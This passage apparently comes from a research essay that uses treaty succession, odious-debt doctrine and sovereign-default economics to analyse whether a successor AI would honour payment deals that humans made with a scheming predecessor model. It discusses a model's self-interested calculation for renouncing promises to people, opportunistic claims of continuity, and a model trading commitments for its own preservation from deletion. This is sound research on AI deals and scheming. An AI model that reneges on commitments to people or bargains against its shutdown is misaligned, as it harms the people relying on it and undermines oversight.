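Daniel O'Connell, an Oxford professor who had advised ten newly independent governments, thought the clean-slate view misrepresented what new states wanted. In *Reflections on the State Succession Convention* (1979), he reports that new states generally found it useful to keep the old treaties. In about a dozen then-recent court cases on extradition, the new state had either relied on a treaty from before independence or agreed that it was still in force. He could name more Western European countries than new states that had refused to continue such treaties.

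One reason was practical. A new state might inherit around 500 treaties, and he knew of only four states that had managed to review them all. When he advised Bangladesh after it separated from Pakistan in 1971, its government did not have a list of the treaties. Finding and examining several hundred of them took three years, by which time events had settled most of the questions. Bangladesh also had trouble deciding how to describe the separation. Calling it secession would weaken its claim to a share of Pakistan's assets, including gold, but it feared that calling it the dissolution of a federation would oblige it to honour Pakistan's treaties.

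O'Connell preferred to presume that treaties continue and let new states leave the ones they disliked. He estimated that about 95% of treaties allow a party to withdraw, so a state could give itself a clean slate within a year. Dumberry finds that the states formed after the Cold War mostly wanted to keep their treaties and settled the details by negotiation, so the two proposals would often produce the same result. The Czech Republic negotiated with every partner and kept nearly all of its treaties. The proposals differ most when neither state acts, which is common when a new government has few lawyers. O'Connell would then keep the treaty in force, while Dumberry would let it lapse unless the two states had behaved as if it continued.

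O'Connell's evidence comes largely from his own clients and mostly concerns treaties that benefit both sides. A new state that keeps an extradition treaty gives up little and can ask for its own fugitives back. Model A's promise is different, because people have already paid and Model B would get nothing for complying. New states' willingness to keep useful treaties is therefore weak evidence that Model B would keep a promise that doesn't benefit it. A right to withdraw within a year would also make the promise nearly worthless.

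O'Connell describes a more encouraging rule at the International Labour Organization, which new states wanted to join. It admitted them only if they accepted the labour conventions that had applied to their territory before independence. People could similarly deploy Model B only if it accepts Model A's promise. That would answer the objection that Model B never agreed, but its acceptance would not show that it was sincere.

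### Dividing debts, and the Yugoslav settlement

The 1983 Vienna Convention on state property, archives and debts follows a similar pattern. A former colony inherits none of the colonial power's debt unless the two agree otherwise. When a state breaks up or loses part of its territory, the new states take an "equitable proportion" of the debt unless they agree on another division. That share should reflect the property, rights and interests each receives in connection with the debt. Much like Madison's test, this ties what a successor owes to what it receives.

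The proportion is hard to work out. Suppose a federation owes 90 million for a railway and splits into two states, one with two-thirds of the people and the other with two-thirds of the track. The state with more track would owe 30 million if they divided the debt by population and 60 million if they divided it by track. The Convention's wording favours dividing the debt by track, but it gives no formula, and either state could argue that other circumstances make its preferred division fairer.

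Few governments accepted these rules. Aust, a former British legal adviser, records in *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in Respect of State Property, Archives* that the 1983 conference adopted the text by 54 votes to 11, with 11 abstentions. Fifteen states had to consent before it could enter into force, and only seven had done so by August 2009. Aust blames its vague reliance on equity and its emphasis on colonies, which made it little help when a state broke up. According to LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of State Property, Archives*, some governments that stayed out also complained that it did not deal properly with debts to private people and companies.

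Yugoslavia's collapse in the early 1990s seriously tested the rules. Serbia and Montenegro, which called themselves the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, insisted they were the old state and not one of its successors. A continuing state normally keeps its property abroad and its seats in international organisations, so the other republics had good reason to resist. Even identifying the property was hard, because the Convention leaves that to the old state's own law, and Yugoslav law held that much property belonged to society as a whole, not to the state. The republics had also become independent on different dates.

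Negotiations dragged on until Slobodan Milošević fell from power in 2000. On 29 June 2001 Yugoslavia's five successor states signed an Agreement on Succession Issues, which entered into force in 2004. It has about fifty pages of annexes but does not mention the 1983 Convention, although three of the five states had agreed to be bound by it. Aust found that some of the Convention's articles on archives had helped, but that the states settled the debts through "lengthy and shrewd bargaining". Czechoslovakia's two successors reached agreement more easily. They divided property and debts roughly two to one, in line with their populations, and Aust says the Convention's equitable principles inspired the split.

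The Federal Republic of Yugoslavia and Bangladesh both had reasons to choose between being a continuing state and a new one based on the benefits and obligations that came with each. A later AI could do the same if nobody had settled beforehand whether it continued the earlier model. Model B might claim to be Model A's continuation when people still owed Model A money, and a new party when Model A's debt of 100 units fell due.

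## The view that some inherited debts are illegitimate

Under the continuity rule, a successor government owes everything its predecessor owed, and under the clean slate rule, a new state owes almost nothing it has not accepted. The odious-debt view requires judging each debt separately, so a successor would repay a loan that built a railway but refuse to repay one that a dictator stole, even if the same bank made both.

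### Sack's three tests

Alexander Sack, a Russian émigré lawyer then lecturing in Paris, set out this view in a 1927 French treatise on how political and territorial changes affect public debts. He thought debts should normally pass to successors, because international trade and finance would otherwise break down. But he held that a state's debts must serve its needs and interests. If a loan did not serve them, and the lender knew this, the debt was personal to the regime that had borrowed and lapsed when that regime fell.

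*The Dilemma of Odious Debts* (Buchheit, Gulati and Thompson, 2007) reduces his definition to three tests, and a debt must meet all of them to count as odious.

- No consent: a despotic government took on the debt, which most later writers read as meaning that the people had not agreed to it.
- No benefit: the loan served a purpose contrary to the interests of the country, such as enriching the ruler or crushing a revolt.
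- Knowledge: the lender knew this when it lent.

The category is therefore narrow. A loan to an elected government still binds its successors, however wasteful it was, and so does a loan to a tyrant for building a bridge. If the tyrant said he was borrowing for a bridge and then stole the money, the country still owes the debt, provided the bank honestly believed him.

*The Doctrine of Odious Debts*, from the campaign group Probe International, translates passages containing two details that summaries often omit. The country must still repay to the extent that it gained "real advantages" from the loan. And a new regime may refuse an odious debt even if it is as despotic as the old one, because the debt was never the country's.

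Sack proposed that an international tribunal, rather than the new government, judge inherited debts. The government would have to prove that the loan had harmed the country's interests and that the lender had known this. The lender could then reply by showing that the country had benefited. Ludington and Gulati, in *A Convenient Untruth* (2008), read him as requiring the government to prove the absence of consent as well. On either reading, a government that cannot prove its case has to pay, which is a serious obstacle when the best evidence of what a bank knew is in the bank's own files.

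### Cuba's debts after the war of 1898

The main precedent predates Sack's book and comes from the 1898 peace talks in Paris, held after the United States defeated Spain in a war over Cuba, a Spanish colony in revolt. The two governments spent the first two weeks on Cuba's debts, estimated at between $406 million and $520 million. Ludington and colleagues trace most of the borrowing to Spain's war against Cuban rebels from 1868 to 1878 and its expeditions to Mexico and Santo Domingo. Spain had sold bonds in Europe to consolidate these debts, pledging Cuban customs revenue and taxes as security and adding its own guarantee.

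Spain argued that obligations belong to a territory and its people and pass with them to a new sovereign. It thought it unjust for a sovereign that had lost a colony to keep owing the money borrowed to govern it. Spain asked the Americans to take over only debts it had lawfully contracted for Cuba's service or charged to the island's treasury. The Spanish delegates also cited precedents, including a £15 million payment that they said the thirteen American colonies had made to Britain for colonial debts. The Americans replied that the colonies had never made such a payment.

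The American delegates had come determined to accept none of the debt. They insisted that Spain "relinquish" Cuba rather than "transfer" it to the United States, so that no debts would come with the territory. Their main argument was that the debt was Spain's own. Cuba had no legal power to borrow, and Spain controlled its finances and had issued and guaranteed the bonds. Until 1861 the island's revenue had been well above the cost of its government, and it began to run a deficit only when Spain charged it for colonial wars.

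The Americans made the moral argument that campaigners remember only after this. They argued that if a minority of Cubans had supported the revolts, it would be wrong to make everyone pay for suppressing them, and that if most Cubans had supported them, it would be worse, because they would be paying for the war against their own independence. The Americans had little sympathy for the bondholders, who in their view had taken a notorious risk from the start.

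Spain then offered to let arbitrators divide the debts, with the United States responsible only for money spent on improving Cuba. The American delegates privately cabled President McKinley to ask whether they might encourage the Cubans to accept debts for existing peaceful public works. The two sides were briefly close to agreeing that Cuba should pay for public works but not for military spending. The final treaty assigned no debt to Cuba or the United States, and the bondholders never recovered the full amount.

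The negotiations support Sack's benefit test well, since even Spain came to accept a version of it. They support his consent test less clearly. The American delegates complained that Spain had imposed the debt on Cubans without their consent, and Buchheit and colleagues count this as a separate argument. But Ludington and colleagues point out that the delegates never denied that Spain, as sovereign, had been entitled to borrow on Cuba's behalf. The United States had also just won a war and could have refused to pay regardless of the law, so its refusal is weak evidence that the law allowed it.

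### Whether the doctrine is law

The doctrine has little support in state practice, which customary law requires. The legal scholar Anna Gelpern, whom Buchheit and colleagues quote, observed in 2005 that no national or international tribunal had relied on odious debt to invalidate a state's obligation. Supporters still had to cite the Cuban negotiations and the Tinoco arbitration, and the decision in that arbitration did not depend on whether Tinoco was a despot.

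Later attempts to establish the doctrine have mostly failed. Mauro Megliani's *The Odious Debt Doctrine* (German Law Journal, 2024) recounts that the United Nations expert who did the preparatory work for the 1983 convention on state debts proposed including the doctrine, but governments left it out. Indonesia at first refused to take on Dutch debts for military operations against its independence movement, but in 1949 it agreed to pay part of them. In the 1990s Iran told the tribunal that hears its claims against the United States that a contract of the Shah's government was odious. The tribunal declined to decide whether the doctrine existed, but said it would apply only when one state replaces another. If that is right, the doctrine does not cover a country that overthrows its own dictator, which is the case its modern supporters care about most.

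Sack also had less personal authority than it seemed. International courts may consult the writings of leading scholars, and campaigners, including Probe International, have presented him as a former tsarist minister. Ludington and Gulati searched the records of his life and found that he was never a minister and was not a leading scholar of public international law. He later taught in New York, where his writing consistently favoured creditors.

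The book *The doctrine of odious debt in international law* defends the doctrine against this scepticism. It argues from state practice that a loan does not bind a country if the lender knowingly helped to subjugate or defraud its people, and it defines "odious" by reference to existing international law. That definition would make the term less vague, but it would not explain why governments with strong grounds for using the doctrine so rarely rely on it. Democratic South Africa, for example, did not invoke it when it took over the debts of apartheid.

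### Iraq in 2003 and 2004

Saddam Hussein's government owed about $125 billion when an American-led invasion removed it in 2003. Iraq's case for not repaying the debt was among the strongest any debtor has had. Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, told the Senate that much of the money had gone into weapons, palaces and the means of repression. The free-market Cato Institute and the charity Oxfam both called for debt relief. American officials also worried that creditors might use American courts to seize the oil revenue that was supposed to pay for the war. In November 2004 the Iraqi National Assembly adopted a resolution that found a strong legal basis for calling the debts odious and unenforceable.

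Even so, as Buchheit and colleagues report, Iraq's government chose not to base its request for relief on the doctrine. It asked its creditors to cancel 80% of the Saddam-era debt, and they agreed. An 80% cut to the whole $125 billion would be $100 billion. The creditors cancelled most of the debt without conceding that Iraq had never owed it, so the largest reduction people associate with the doctrine is not a precedent for it.

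The government was probably sensible to negotiate. Under Sack's tests, it would have had to examine each loan, prove what the lender knew, and repay any loan that had funded something useful. Negotiation covered all the debt at once and did not alarm future lenders. The doctrine may still have helped as a threat. Megliani notes that a debtor can raise it as a political argument in negotiations even if it is not a rule of international law. But Iraq also had the support of the United States, which poorer debtors with similar complaints lacked.

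### Defences in ordinary domestic law

Buchheit and colleagues doubt that governments will ever agree on which regimes are odious. They suggest that a successor could do nearly as well with ordinary contract law, because many loans to governments fall under New York law and allow lenders to sue there. They test the idea on three loans to Ruritania, an imaginary republic. In the Corrupt Loan, the lender knows that officials will steal some or all of the money. In the Suspicious Loan, the lender suspects this but does not know. In the Utterly Fatuous Loan, an honest elected government borrows to have Nobel-winning economists count every grain of sand in the Ruritanian desert.

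American courts do not enforce contracts that a party obtained by bribery. They may also reject claims from people who took part in the wrongdoing. James Adler, for example, paid more than $5 million in bribes and commissions to share in the proceeds of inflated Nigerian government contracts, which turned out not to exist. The courts refused to help him recover his money, even though their refusal let the people who had cheated him keep it.

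The law of agency supports this view most strongly. An agent normally has authority to act only for the benefit of the principal, here the country and its people. The principal usually bears the risk of a dishonest agent, because business would be very slow if lenders had to check every signature. But if the circumstances are suspicious, the lender has to investigate. In one case, the treasurer of the Anaconda Corporation signed a guarantee for another company's debt, from which Anaconda gained nothing. The court held that the guarantee did not bind Anaconda, because the recipient should have asked questions. If the treasurer had convincingly claimed to be borrowing for Anaconda itself, the company would have owed the money even if he had meant to steal it.

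On these principles, Ruritania could refuse to repay the Corrupt Loan. Whether it had to repay the Suspicious Loan would depend on how carefully the lender had investigated, and a lender to a government known for theft would have to investigate more carefully. Ruritania would have to repay the Utterly Fatuous Loan, because an agent's stupidity does not release the principal from the debt.

A lender might object that Ruritania cannot complain of the corruption because it took part through its old government. The three authors answer with a 1995 case in which a court let a receiver recover money for companies that a swindler had used to run a Ponzi scheme. Once the swindler had lost control of the companies, he could no longer profit from their claims, so there was no longer a reason to block them. A new government is in much the same position as the receiver.

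This approach spares judges from having to decide whether a regime was despotic, and evidence of widespread corruption can be enough to make the other side explain itself. But it is better suited to theft than to repression. If a dictator borrows openly to buy tanks and then buys them, nobody has taken a bribe, and the loan agreement may describe that very purchase. Much of Iraq's debt was of this kind. Proponents of these defences accept that they would not cover every odious loan.

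### Repaying only the benefit

Megliani answers the sceptics with a less drastic version of the doctrine. If an odious loan were simply void, lenders could lose everything, and the United States and Britain, whose courts hear most of these disputes, would be unlikely to adopt such a rule. He therefore proposes that countries write Sack's tests into their own law but still require the debtor to repay whatever part of the loan benefited its people.

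He finds signs of this compromise throughout the history. After the Boer War, Britain refused to take over the war debts of the defeated Boer republics but then paid some holders of their war notes up to two shillings in the pound, or 10%. The United States paid Spain $20 million for the Philippines in the treaty that left Spain with Cuba's debts, and he regards this as disguised compensation. The Boer example is better because the $20 million bought a large territory and went to the Spanish government, so it is weak evidence of what anyone owed the bondholders.

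To measure the benefit, Megliani sorts government spending by purpose. Spending on schools, hospitals and roads counts as beneficial, but spending on political prisons or police equipment for a repressive state may not. Offices and public companies fall in between, and if a dictatorship bought them, their current value counts as the benefit. If a dictator borrowed 10 million for a ministry building now worth 6 million, his successors would owe 6 million.

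Although the rule is easy to apply to a single building, it is hard to apply to a government's whole budget, because a loan for a hospital lets the government spend its own revenue on the secret police. The hospital may then be the only visible result of a loan that in effect paid for repression. Buchheit and colleagues add that a hospital can make a brutal regime look respectable and keep it in power longer. Even so, children who use the hospital benefit from it, and a rule that ignored this would discourage anyone from building one.

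### Declaring a regime odious before it borrows

In 2006, the economists Michael Kremer and Seema Jayachandran proposed deciding whether a regime's debts would be illegitimate before the loans are made. As Buchheit and colleagues describe the plan, a public and authoritative declaration would name a regime as odious, so later lenders would know that its successors might lawfully refuse to repay them.

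A warning can affect a lender's decision only if it comes before the loan. Suppose a bank wants to earn 5% on a one-year loan and sees a 20% chance that the regime will fall and its successor will refuse to pay. To get back an average of 105 for every 100 it lends, the bank must charge about 31% interest, since 80% of 131.25 is 105. Many regimes could not afford that rate, so the lending might stop before the money did any harm.

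If tribunals rule on debts only after the loans are made, even lenders to respectable governments face a risk. A bank that saw a 2% chance of a later ruling against an honest loan would need to charge about 7.1% interest to earn an expected 5%, and poor countries would pay the difference. Advance declarations largely avoid this cost, because a lender to a government that is not on the list knows its loan is safe. They also remove a successor's temptation to discredit its predecessor to escape a debt.

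The weak point is who would make the declaration. Western governments favoured Saddam Hussein in the early 1980s as a barrier against Iran and condemned him later. Ferdinand Marcos won two presidential elections in the Philippines before he imposed martial law, and he was probably stealing both before and after he imposed it. Ludington and colleagues think the Tinoco case shows how hard it could be to label a regime. Foreign governments disagreed at the time about whether to recognise Tinoco. A declaration might also cut off loans that would have helped ordinary people. Megliani describes a 2015 proposal for a treaty that would address this by exempting loans that meet agreed standards of responsible lending.

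### Model A's authority to speak for Model B

No court has had to apply these tests to an AI system, so applying them to Models A and B is an inference from the law of states and companies. Model A corresponds to the regime that borrowed, and the people who paid it correspond to the lenders. Model B is the successor asked to leave those people 100 units.

In applying the consent test to the deal, it is more useful to ask whether Model A had authority to make promises on behalf of its successors than whether Model B agreed. Model B could not have agreed, because it did not exist when Model A made the deal. But Madison's reply to Jefferson applies here too, since almost no long-term obligation would survive if it needed the agreement of everyone it later bound.

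An agent's authority has to come from the principal, and Model B did nothing to appoint Model A. The developer might have appointed it, in which case the promise could bind the developer, which could fulfill it by controlling how Model B behaves. It is much less clear that the developer could authorize Model A to bind a later system that no longer answers to the developer. The closest case is that of Anaconda's treasurer. Model A took the payment and left Model B to fulfill the promise, an arrangement that should make the other party ask questions.

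Before anyone pays, the developer could publish which models may make promises about their successors and within what limits. This would give people the same advance warning that Kremer and Jayachandran want for lenders. Model B could also ratify the promise later. In agency law, a principal may ratify an unauthorised deal by keeping its benefits while knowing the important facts. If people had placed part of the payment in a fund of computing time, and Model B drew on the fund after learning its terms, it could hardly then claim that Model A had no right to make the deal.

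### What Model B gained and what people knew

Suppose people paid Model A 30 units in exchange for a promise of 100. Model A gave 20 to a cause that Model B does not value and spent 10 on equipment that Model B still uses and that has kept its value. Under Megliani's rule, as under Madison's test, Model B would owe 10 units. People who had accepted a risky bargain for the sake of the 100 would be owed only a third of what they had paid.

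They might reply that Model B gained much more than equipment. In Mohseni's two-period model, people who expect a bad bargain later will halt the transition to a more capable AI. If Model A's promise persuaded them not to halt it, Model B owes its existence to the deal. This argument is strong if Model B values existing or what it can achieve by existing. A court would still find it awkward, because Model B has no earlier condition to compare with its present one, and because the argument would justify almost any burden a predecessor chose to impose.

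The knowledge test is the hardest for people to pass. People bargain with a schemer because it has goals of its own, so they know that Model A is acting for itself and that Model B has agreed to nothing. If they keep careful records to make the deal credible, those records will prove what they knew. They would resemble the holders of Cuban bonds, who knew the risk when they bought them.

Sack thought that even a second despot may refuse the first one's debts, so Model B's own character would not disqualify it from using the defence. But it would be arguing in its own interest, and Sack wanted an independent tribunal for this reason. Model B might also be more persuasive than anyone arguing against it.

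The doctrine only protects a population from having to hand over what belongs to it. If the 100 units are land or energy that people already own, Model B's duty not to take them does not come from Model A's promise, so showing that the promise was odious would not remove that duty. The tests matter when Model B has its own claim, for example to wealth it produced.

### Duress

Sack was concerned with a regime that abuses its people, and his tests don't cover a lender that coerces the regime. Coercion is an obvious worry in an AI deal, because the company that wants the promise, or that hosts the people who want it, can retrain, restrict or delete Model A.

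Contract law generally lets a party escape a promise that someone extracted by an improper threat. Megliani also cites the UNIDROIT Principles, rules that legal experts drafted for international commercial contracts. Under these rules, a party may avoid a contract that unjustifiably gave the other side an excessive advantage from the outset, and unequal bargaining power is one factor. A court may adjust the terms instead of cancelling them. Under this approach, what a party received for its promise matters as well as the pressure it faced. A promise of 100 units in return for 30 might be fair if everyone doubted that Model B would keep it, but the same promise in return for 1 unit would look like exploitation.

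Control alone is probably not duress. Spain accepted the peace treaty of 1898 as a defeated power, and the treaty stood. The consequences of refusing matter more. The company made an offer if Model A could have refused and carried on as before, but a threat if the company would have deleted it for refusing. A case is harder to classify if the company already planned to delete Model A and offered to preserve it in exchange for the promise, because the deal improves Model A's position only by removing a danger the company created. A separate problem is that the company could train Model A to find such offers attractive, and its agreement would then be poor evidence that the terms suited it.

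If Model A did have a defence of duress, Taft's reasoning in the Tinoco case suggests that Model B would inherit it. Model A's failure to complain would be weak evidence against duress unless the developer had given it a way to object and had not harmed other models that used it, because Model A was under the developer's control from when it made the promise until the developer replaced it. Similarly, American courts sometimes pause the time limit on a company's claims while the managers who wronged it are still in charge, because the company could not have sued them during that time.

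## The view that successors pay only when it serves them

Many economists who study government borrowing would have expected democratic South Africa to pay the apartheid government's debts to protect its credit rating. In their view, a successor compares what it would lose by keeping an inherited commitment with what it would lose by breaking it. The commitment's validity matters only if it changes one of those losses.

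### Why lenders cannot rely on the courts

A bankrupt company loses its assets to its creditors, but a government that refuses to pay usually keeps its assets. *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue* (Eaton and Gersovitz, 1981) points out that the borrower's own courts may decline to hear a lender's case. The lender's courts may also decline under sovereign immunity, the doctrine that states are equals and should not judge one another. A lender that wins still has to find property it can seize. Governments rarely used military force to collect debts even before 1929, and the United States had rejected the practice by the 1930s.

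The survey *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default* describes a shift away from "absolute" sovereign immunity over roughly thirty years, though lenders still have much weaker legal remedies against a state than against a company.

In *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, the economists Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff give three reasons why a government might repay its debts. Lenders might hold collateral, a good reputation might help the government borrow again, or lenders might be able to impose sanctions that disrupt its trade and finance. They set collateral aside because most poor countries hold few assets abroad compared with what they owe. Most of the debate is about how far governments repay to protect their reputation and how far they repay to avoid these sanctions.

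### The loss of future credit

Eaton and Gersovitz make the classic argument that countries repay their debts to protect their reputation with lenders. For example, a farming country whose harvests alternate between good and bad might borrow in bad years to feed its people and repay in good ones. It could keep the money in a good year, but it repays because it expects to need another loan when a harvest fails, and lenders would refuse if it had defaulted.

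A country that planned to eventually stop borrowing for good would have no such reason to repay. It would borrow for as long as new loans brought in more than it paid on its existing debt, and repudiate the debt as soon as they didn't. Lenders who understood this would never lend to it.

Each borrower therefore has a credit ceiling, the debt at which the benefit of defaulting equals the cost of losing access to credit. If incomes are predictable, well-informed lenders never lend more than this, so nobody defaults. The threat of default still harms countries that would like to borrow more and would repay, but can't prove they would.

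The credit ceiling can be higher for a country with unstable income than for a stable one, because the unstable country needs credit more, although it may also run into a series of bad years and default. The ceiling can be lower for a fast-growing country, since it may soon have no need to borrow. Letting defaulters borrow again at a higher interest rate does not help, because a borrower that does not intend to repay does not care about the rate.

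### A condition for honouring an inherited commitment

This reasoning reduces to a simple condition if a successor has to decide only once. Let D be what the successor gives up by honouring the commitment now, and G its yearly gain from continued dealings with the people to whom the commitment is owed. Let p be the chance that refusing ends those dealings. The discount factor d is how much the successor values a gain next year relative to the same gain now, so at d = 0.95 it values 100 units next year as much as 95 now.

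If the dealings continue for ever, starting next year, they are worth dG + d²G + d³G and so on, which adds up to dG/(1 − d). Refusing puts this amount at risk with probability p. The successor therefore honours the commitment if

D ≤ p·d·G/(1 − d).

In the running example, Model B gives up 100 units by leaving the promised resource alone, so D = 100. At d = 0.95, d/(1 − d) is 19, and the right-hand side is 19pG.

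| Yearly gain G | Chance p that refusal ends dealings | Value at risk | Model B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 152 | Honour |
| 8 | 0.5 | 76 | Renounce |
| 2 | 1 | 38 | Renounce |

With a yearly gain of 8, Model B honours the promise only if the chance of losing the dealings is at least about 66%. If refusal is certain to end the dealings, the yearly gain must be at least about 5.3. Model B also renounces the promise if it is too impatient, which with G = 8 and p = 1 means a d below about 0.93.

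A small offer that people make to Model B every year counts because it adds to G, while Model A's sincerity and the size of the original payment are not part of the condition.

Model B can also pay part of what it owes. When the value at risk is 76, it will not give up 100 units, but it would give up 60 rather than lose the dealings if people insisted on that much. Bulow and Rogoff analyse the rescheduling of government debts as this kind of bargaining. People who are owed 100 may therefore recover a large part of it from a successor that would never pay in full.

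### What determines the chance of punishment

Punishment is not certain. Eaton and Gersovitz describe American laws of the time that denied foreign aid and trade preferences to any country that repudiated contracts with American citizens without taking steps to make amends. The president could waive the aid penalty if the national interest required it. A debtor that mattered to American foreign policy could therefore reasonably hope that p was well below 1.

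Lenders also find it harder to punish many debtors at once. By the end of 1935, during the Great Depression, Latin American borrowers had stopped paying interest on 77% of the dollar loans that Americans held, though many later resumed some payments. Eaton and Gersovitz suggest that countries in similar trouble may act together politically, which reduces the penalty each of them faces for defaulting.

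They recommend penalties that apply automatically, and argue that severe ones can benefit the borrower as well as the lender. Lenders can safely lend more to a country that would suffer badly for defaulting, so the penalty serves as collateral. But a country that defaults in a depression gets relief, much as it would from insurance, and a severe penalty takes that relief away.

When a model inherits a commitment, one party gains from a credible promise and another faces the penalty for breaking it. Model A could get more in return for its promise if people were certain to have leverage over Model B, but Model B would bear all of the risk.

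### The defaulter who saves instead

Bulow and Rogoff (1988) argue in *Sovereign Debt* that the threat of losing future credit cannot by itself support any lending, because a country that defaults can put the money it would have repaid in a foreign bank and draw on those savings in bad years.

In the farming example, suppose the country borrows 10 in each bad year and repays 10.5 in the good year that follows. In one good year, it defaults on the 10.5 and deposits 10 abroad at 5% interest. In the next bad year, it withdraws 10.5 when it would otherwise have borrowed 10. In the good year after that, it deposits 10 again when it would otherwise have repaid 10.5. It is better off by 0.5 every year and no longer needs its lenders.

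Real harvests are less regular, so in Bulow and Rogoff's general proof the country buys insurance, always paid for in advance, that pays out when its income is low. When its debt peaks relative to the value of its future output, the payments it was going to make to lenders are enough to buy at least as much protection as the loans gave it. It should therefore default. Lenders can work this out, so they never lend.

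The proof assumes that the country is small, that foreign investors compete for its business, and that it can hold assets abroad. It also assumes that those investors keep their promises, because courts in their countries enforce them. A defaulter can switch from borrowing to saving only if someone reliable will hold the savings.

Eaton and Gersovitz had seen part of this problem, noting that creditors might seize a defaulter's foreign deposits. In late 1979, for example, banks impounded Iran's balances abroad. Bulow and Rogoff agree that seizure deters default but classify it as a legal sanction. Under their second theorem, which allows for such sanctions, a country can owe at most the present value of the penalties its creditors can impose, and a good repayment record does not raise that limit.

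Trade sanctions may be more useful to creditors than seizing assets. If banks refuse to transfer a defaulting country's money or finance its shipments, the country may have to barter. Eaton and Gersovitz therefore expect creditors to lend more to countries that import a lot relative to their income.

Bulow and Rogoff also cite evidence against the view that countries repay to protect their reputations. Historical studies had found that a country's repayment record did little to explain its ability to borrow, while the size of its economy and its trade helped explain it. Countries usually had to settle old defaults before they could get new loans. Lenders also have their contracts judged in the courts of creditor countries. If only reputation mattered, lenders should be as willing to use the debtor's courts.

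In the repayment condition, G should include only what the successor cannot get elsewhere. Suppose people supply Model B with goods and services worth 8 units a year to it, but it could replace 6 of those units from a stockpile or other suppliers. Then G is 2, and Model B renounces the promise even if punishment is certain. It also has an incentive to build up the stockpile before renouncing the promise.

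### Reputation outside the loan market

Bulow and Rogoff allow one exception. If a default made other countries distrust the debtor in trade talks, the cost of the resulting trade war could support some lending. They treat this as another external cost that limits how much a country can borrow.

Cole and Kehoe, economists then at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, build a theory on the same idea. Governments make many agreements at once, on matters such as trade, defence and investment. If one broken promise makes partners in all these areas distrust a government, it can lose much more than credit, including things that savings in a foreign bank cannot replace, such as a military ally. In their model, this general reputation can support large debts.

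The theory assumes that other partners treat a default as evidence about the government's character and not only its finances. That is plausible if a single group of people makes all the decisions, but less so if everyone can see that the government had special reasons to refuse a particular debt.

### How large the penalty has been

Graf von Luckner and Horn (2025) collected data on all 54,881 loans and bonds that private foreign creditors provided to 120 emerging and developing economies since 1970. They found that governments almost always kept some access to credit, even in years of outright default. But defaulters had fewer creditors and made fewer and smaller loan agreements, and their new borrowing fell by more than 50% for over a decade.

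This penalty is milder than permanent exclusion. If refusing halves Model B's yearly gain of 8 for ten years, the value at risk is only about 30 units, which is too little to protect a promise worth 100. If the whole gain stopped forever, the value at risk would be 152.

The calculation is rough, because a country that borrows half as much does not necessarily lose half the benefit of borrowing. Governments also tend to default when their economies are already in trouble, so lenders might have cut back anyway. The fall in borrowing could reflect a damaged reputation, legal obstacles or both.

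### What lenders learn from a new government

A government that has just taken power has no record of its own. The political scientist Michael Tomz (2007) argues that reputation matters, using a theory of how lenders judge borrowers they do not know well. The review *Debt Default and History* describes the three types of government in his theory. Stalwarts always pay. Fair-weather borrowers pay in good times but not always in bad ones, and lemons fail to pay in bad times and sometimes in good ones. Lenders cannot see a government's type, so they start with a guess and revise it as they watch what the government does.

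Suppose a lender thinks a new government has a 20% chance of being a stalwart, which always pays, a 50% chance of being fair-weather, which pays in every good year and 40% of bad years, and a 30% chance of being a lemon, which pays in half of good years and never in bad ones. If the government pays in a good year, the chance that it is a stalwart rises only to about 24%, because most governments would have paid. If it pays in a bad year, the chance rises to 50%, and the lender can rule out a lemon.

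This gives a distrusted successor a reason to pay even an unfair inherited debt. Paying shows lenders what type it is, especially when paying is hard. A government that inherits a good reputation has less to prove, but lenders may not let it keep that reputation. If they were 90% sure that the old government was a stalwart, they might go back to being 20% sure about the new one after a revolution, because they had been judging the people in charge and not the country.

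*Sovereign Risk and Government Change* summarises research showing that elections worry investors most when they could bring a sharp change of party, when the country has recently changed its regime, or when few institutions restrain its leaders. Lenders may revise their views before a payment falls due. Fourakis (2025), in *Sovereign Default and Government Reputation*, finds evidence that bondholders learn from a government's policies whether it is a "responsible" type, which is less likely to default.

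A record of payment is weaker evidence of reliability if a government can become unreliable without anyone noticing. *Reputation and Sovereign Default*, by Amador and Phelan, models a government that switches back and forth between a type that cannot default and an opportunistic type that defaults whenever it benefits from doing so. Until it defaults, the opportunistic type borrows exactly as the reliable one would, so even years of payment don't show which type the government is.

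Applied to AI, Tomz's theory implies that people should give little weight to Model A's record once Model B replaces it, unless they have reason to think the two models have similar goals. If Model B then gave up the 100 units when it badly needed them, people would learn much more than from a promise it could keep without sacrifice. But Amador and Phelan's model suggests that even this should not be treated as proof.

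### Whether lenders punish a principled refusal

If lenders punish a refusal to repay because of what they infer about the borrower, the borrower's motive should matter. In her 2014 history *Rethinking Sovereign Debt*, the legal scholar Odette Lienau challenges the assumption that a new regime must repay its predecessor's loans or lose its reputation. She argues that this rule became the consensus for historical reasons and that capital markets could work without it. According to New Books Network's *Rethinking Sovereign Debt*, she wants creditors to recognise "principled default", in which a new regime refuses to repay debts because the old regime had no right to take them on.

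Lienau's argument relies on creditors differing from one another. According to an essay from the London School of Economics, creditors have historically interpreted the same politicised repudiation in different ways. A bank that financed a dictator's secret police may expect the next government to repudiate its loan, while a bank that wants to finance a port may see no threat to itself. The Soviet repudiation of 1918 is one of the cases she relies on.

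Her argument lowers p in the condition. If only one creditor in five sees a refusal as a reason to stay away, p is 0.2, and the value at risk in the table's first case falls from 152 to about 30. Moral arguments can therefore change what a purely self-interested successor does, because they change how others respond to it.

An opportunistic government can also call a debt illegitimate to avoid paying it, so lenders who believed every such claim would be easy to cheat. They can check the claim against what the government goes on paying. Suppose a successor owes 100, of which 20 paid for repression and 80 paid for roads. Refusing the 20 and paying the 80 is evidence that it is acting on principle, because an opportunist would rather keep the 80. Lenders have no such evidence if it refuses all 100, since it then gives up nothing.

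LSE's *Book Review* (2014) asks what would make competing creditors accept more flexible rules. Profit might be enough, since a creditor who correctly believes that a principled defaulter will repay new loans can earn money by lending to it while others stay away, even without any sympathy for the new regime. But the creditor needs good information about the regime's motives, which is scarcest soon after a revolution, when the government usually has to decide whether to pay the old debts.

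### When power shifts before the promise falls due

So far we have assumed that G and p stay the same between the day of the promise and the day it falls due. If they fall, a promise that looked safe when the parties made it may later be worth nothing. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell used this kind of commitment problem to explain why countries go to war when a settlement would leave both better off.

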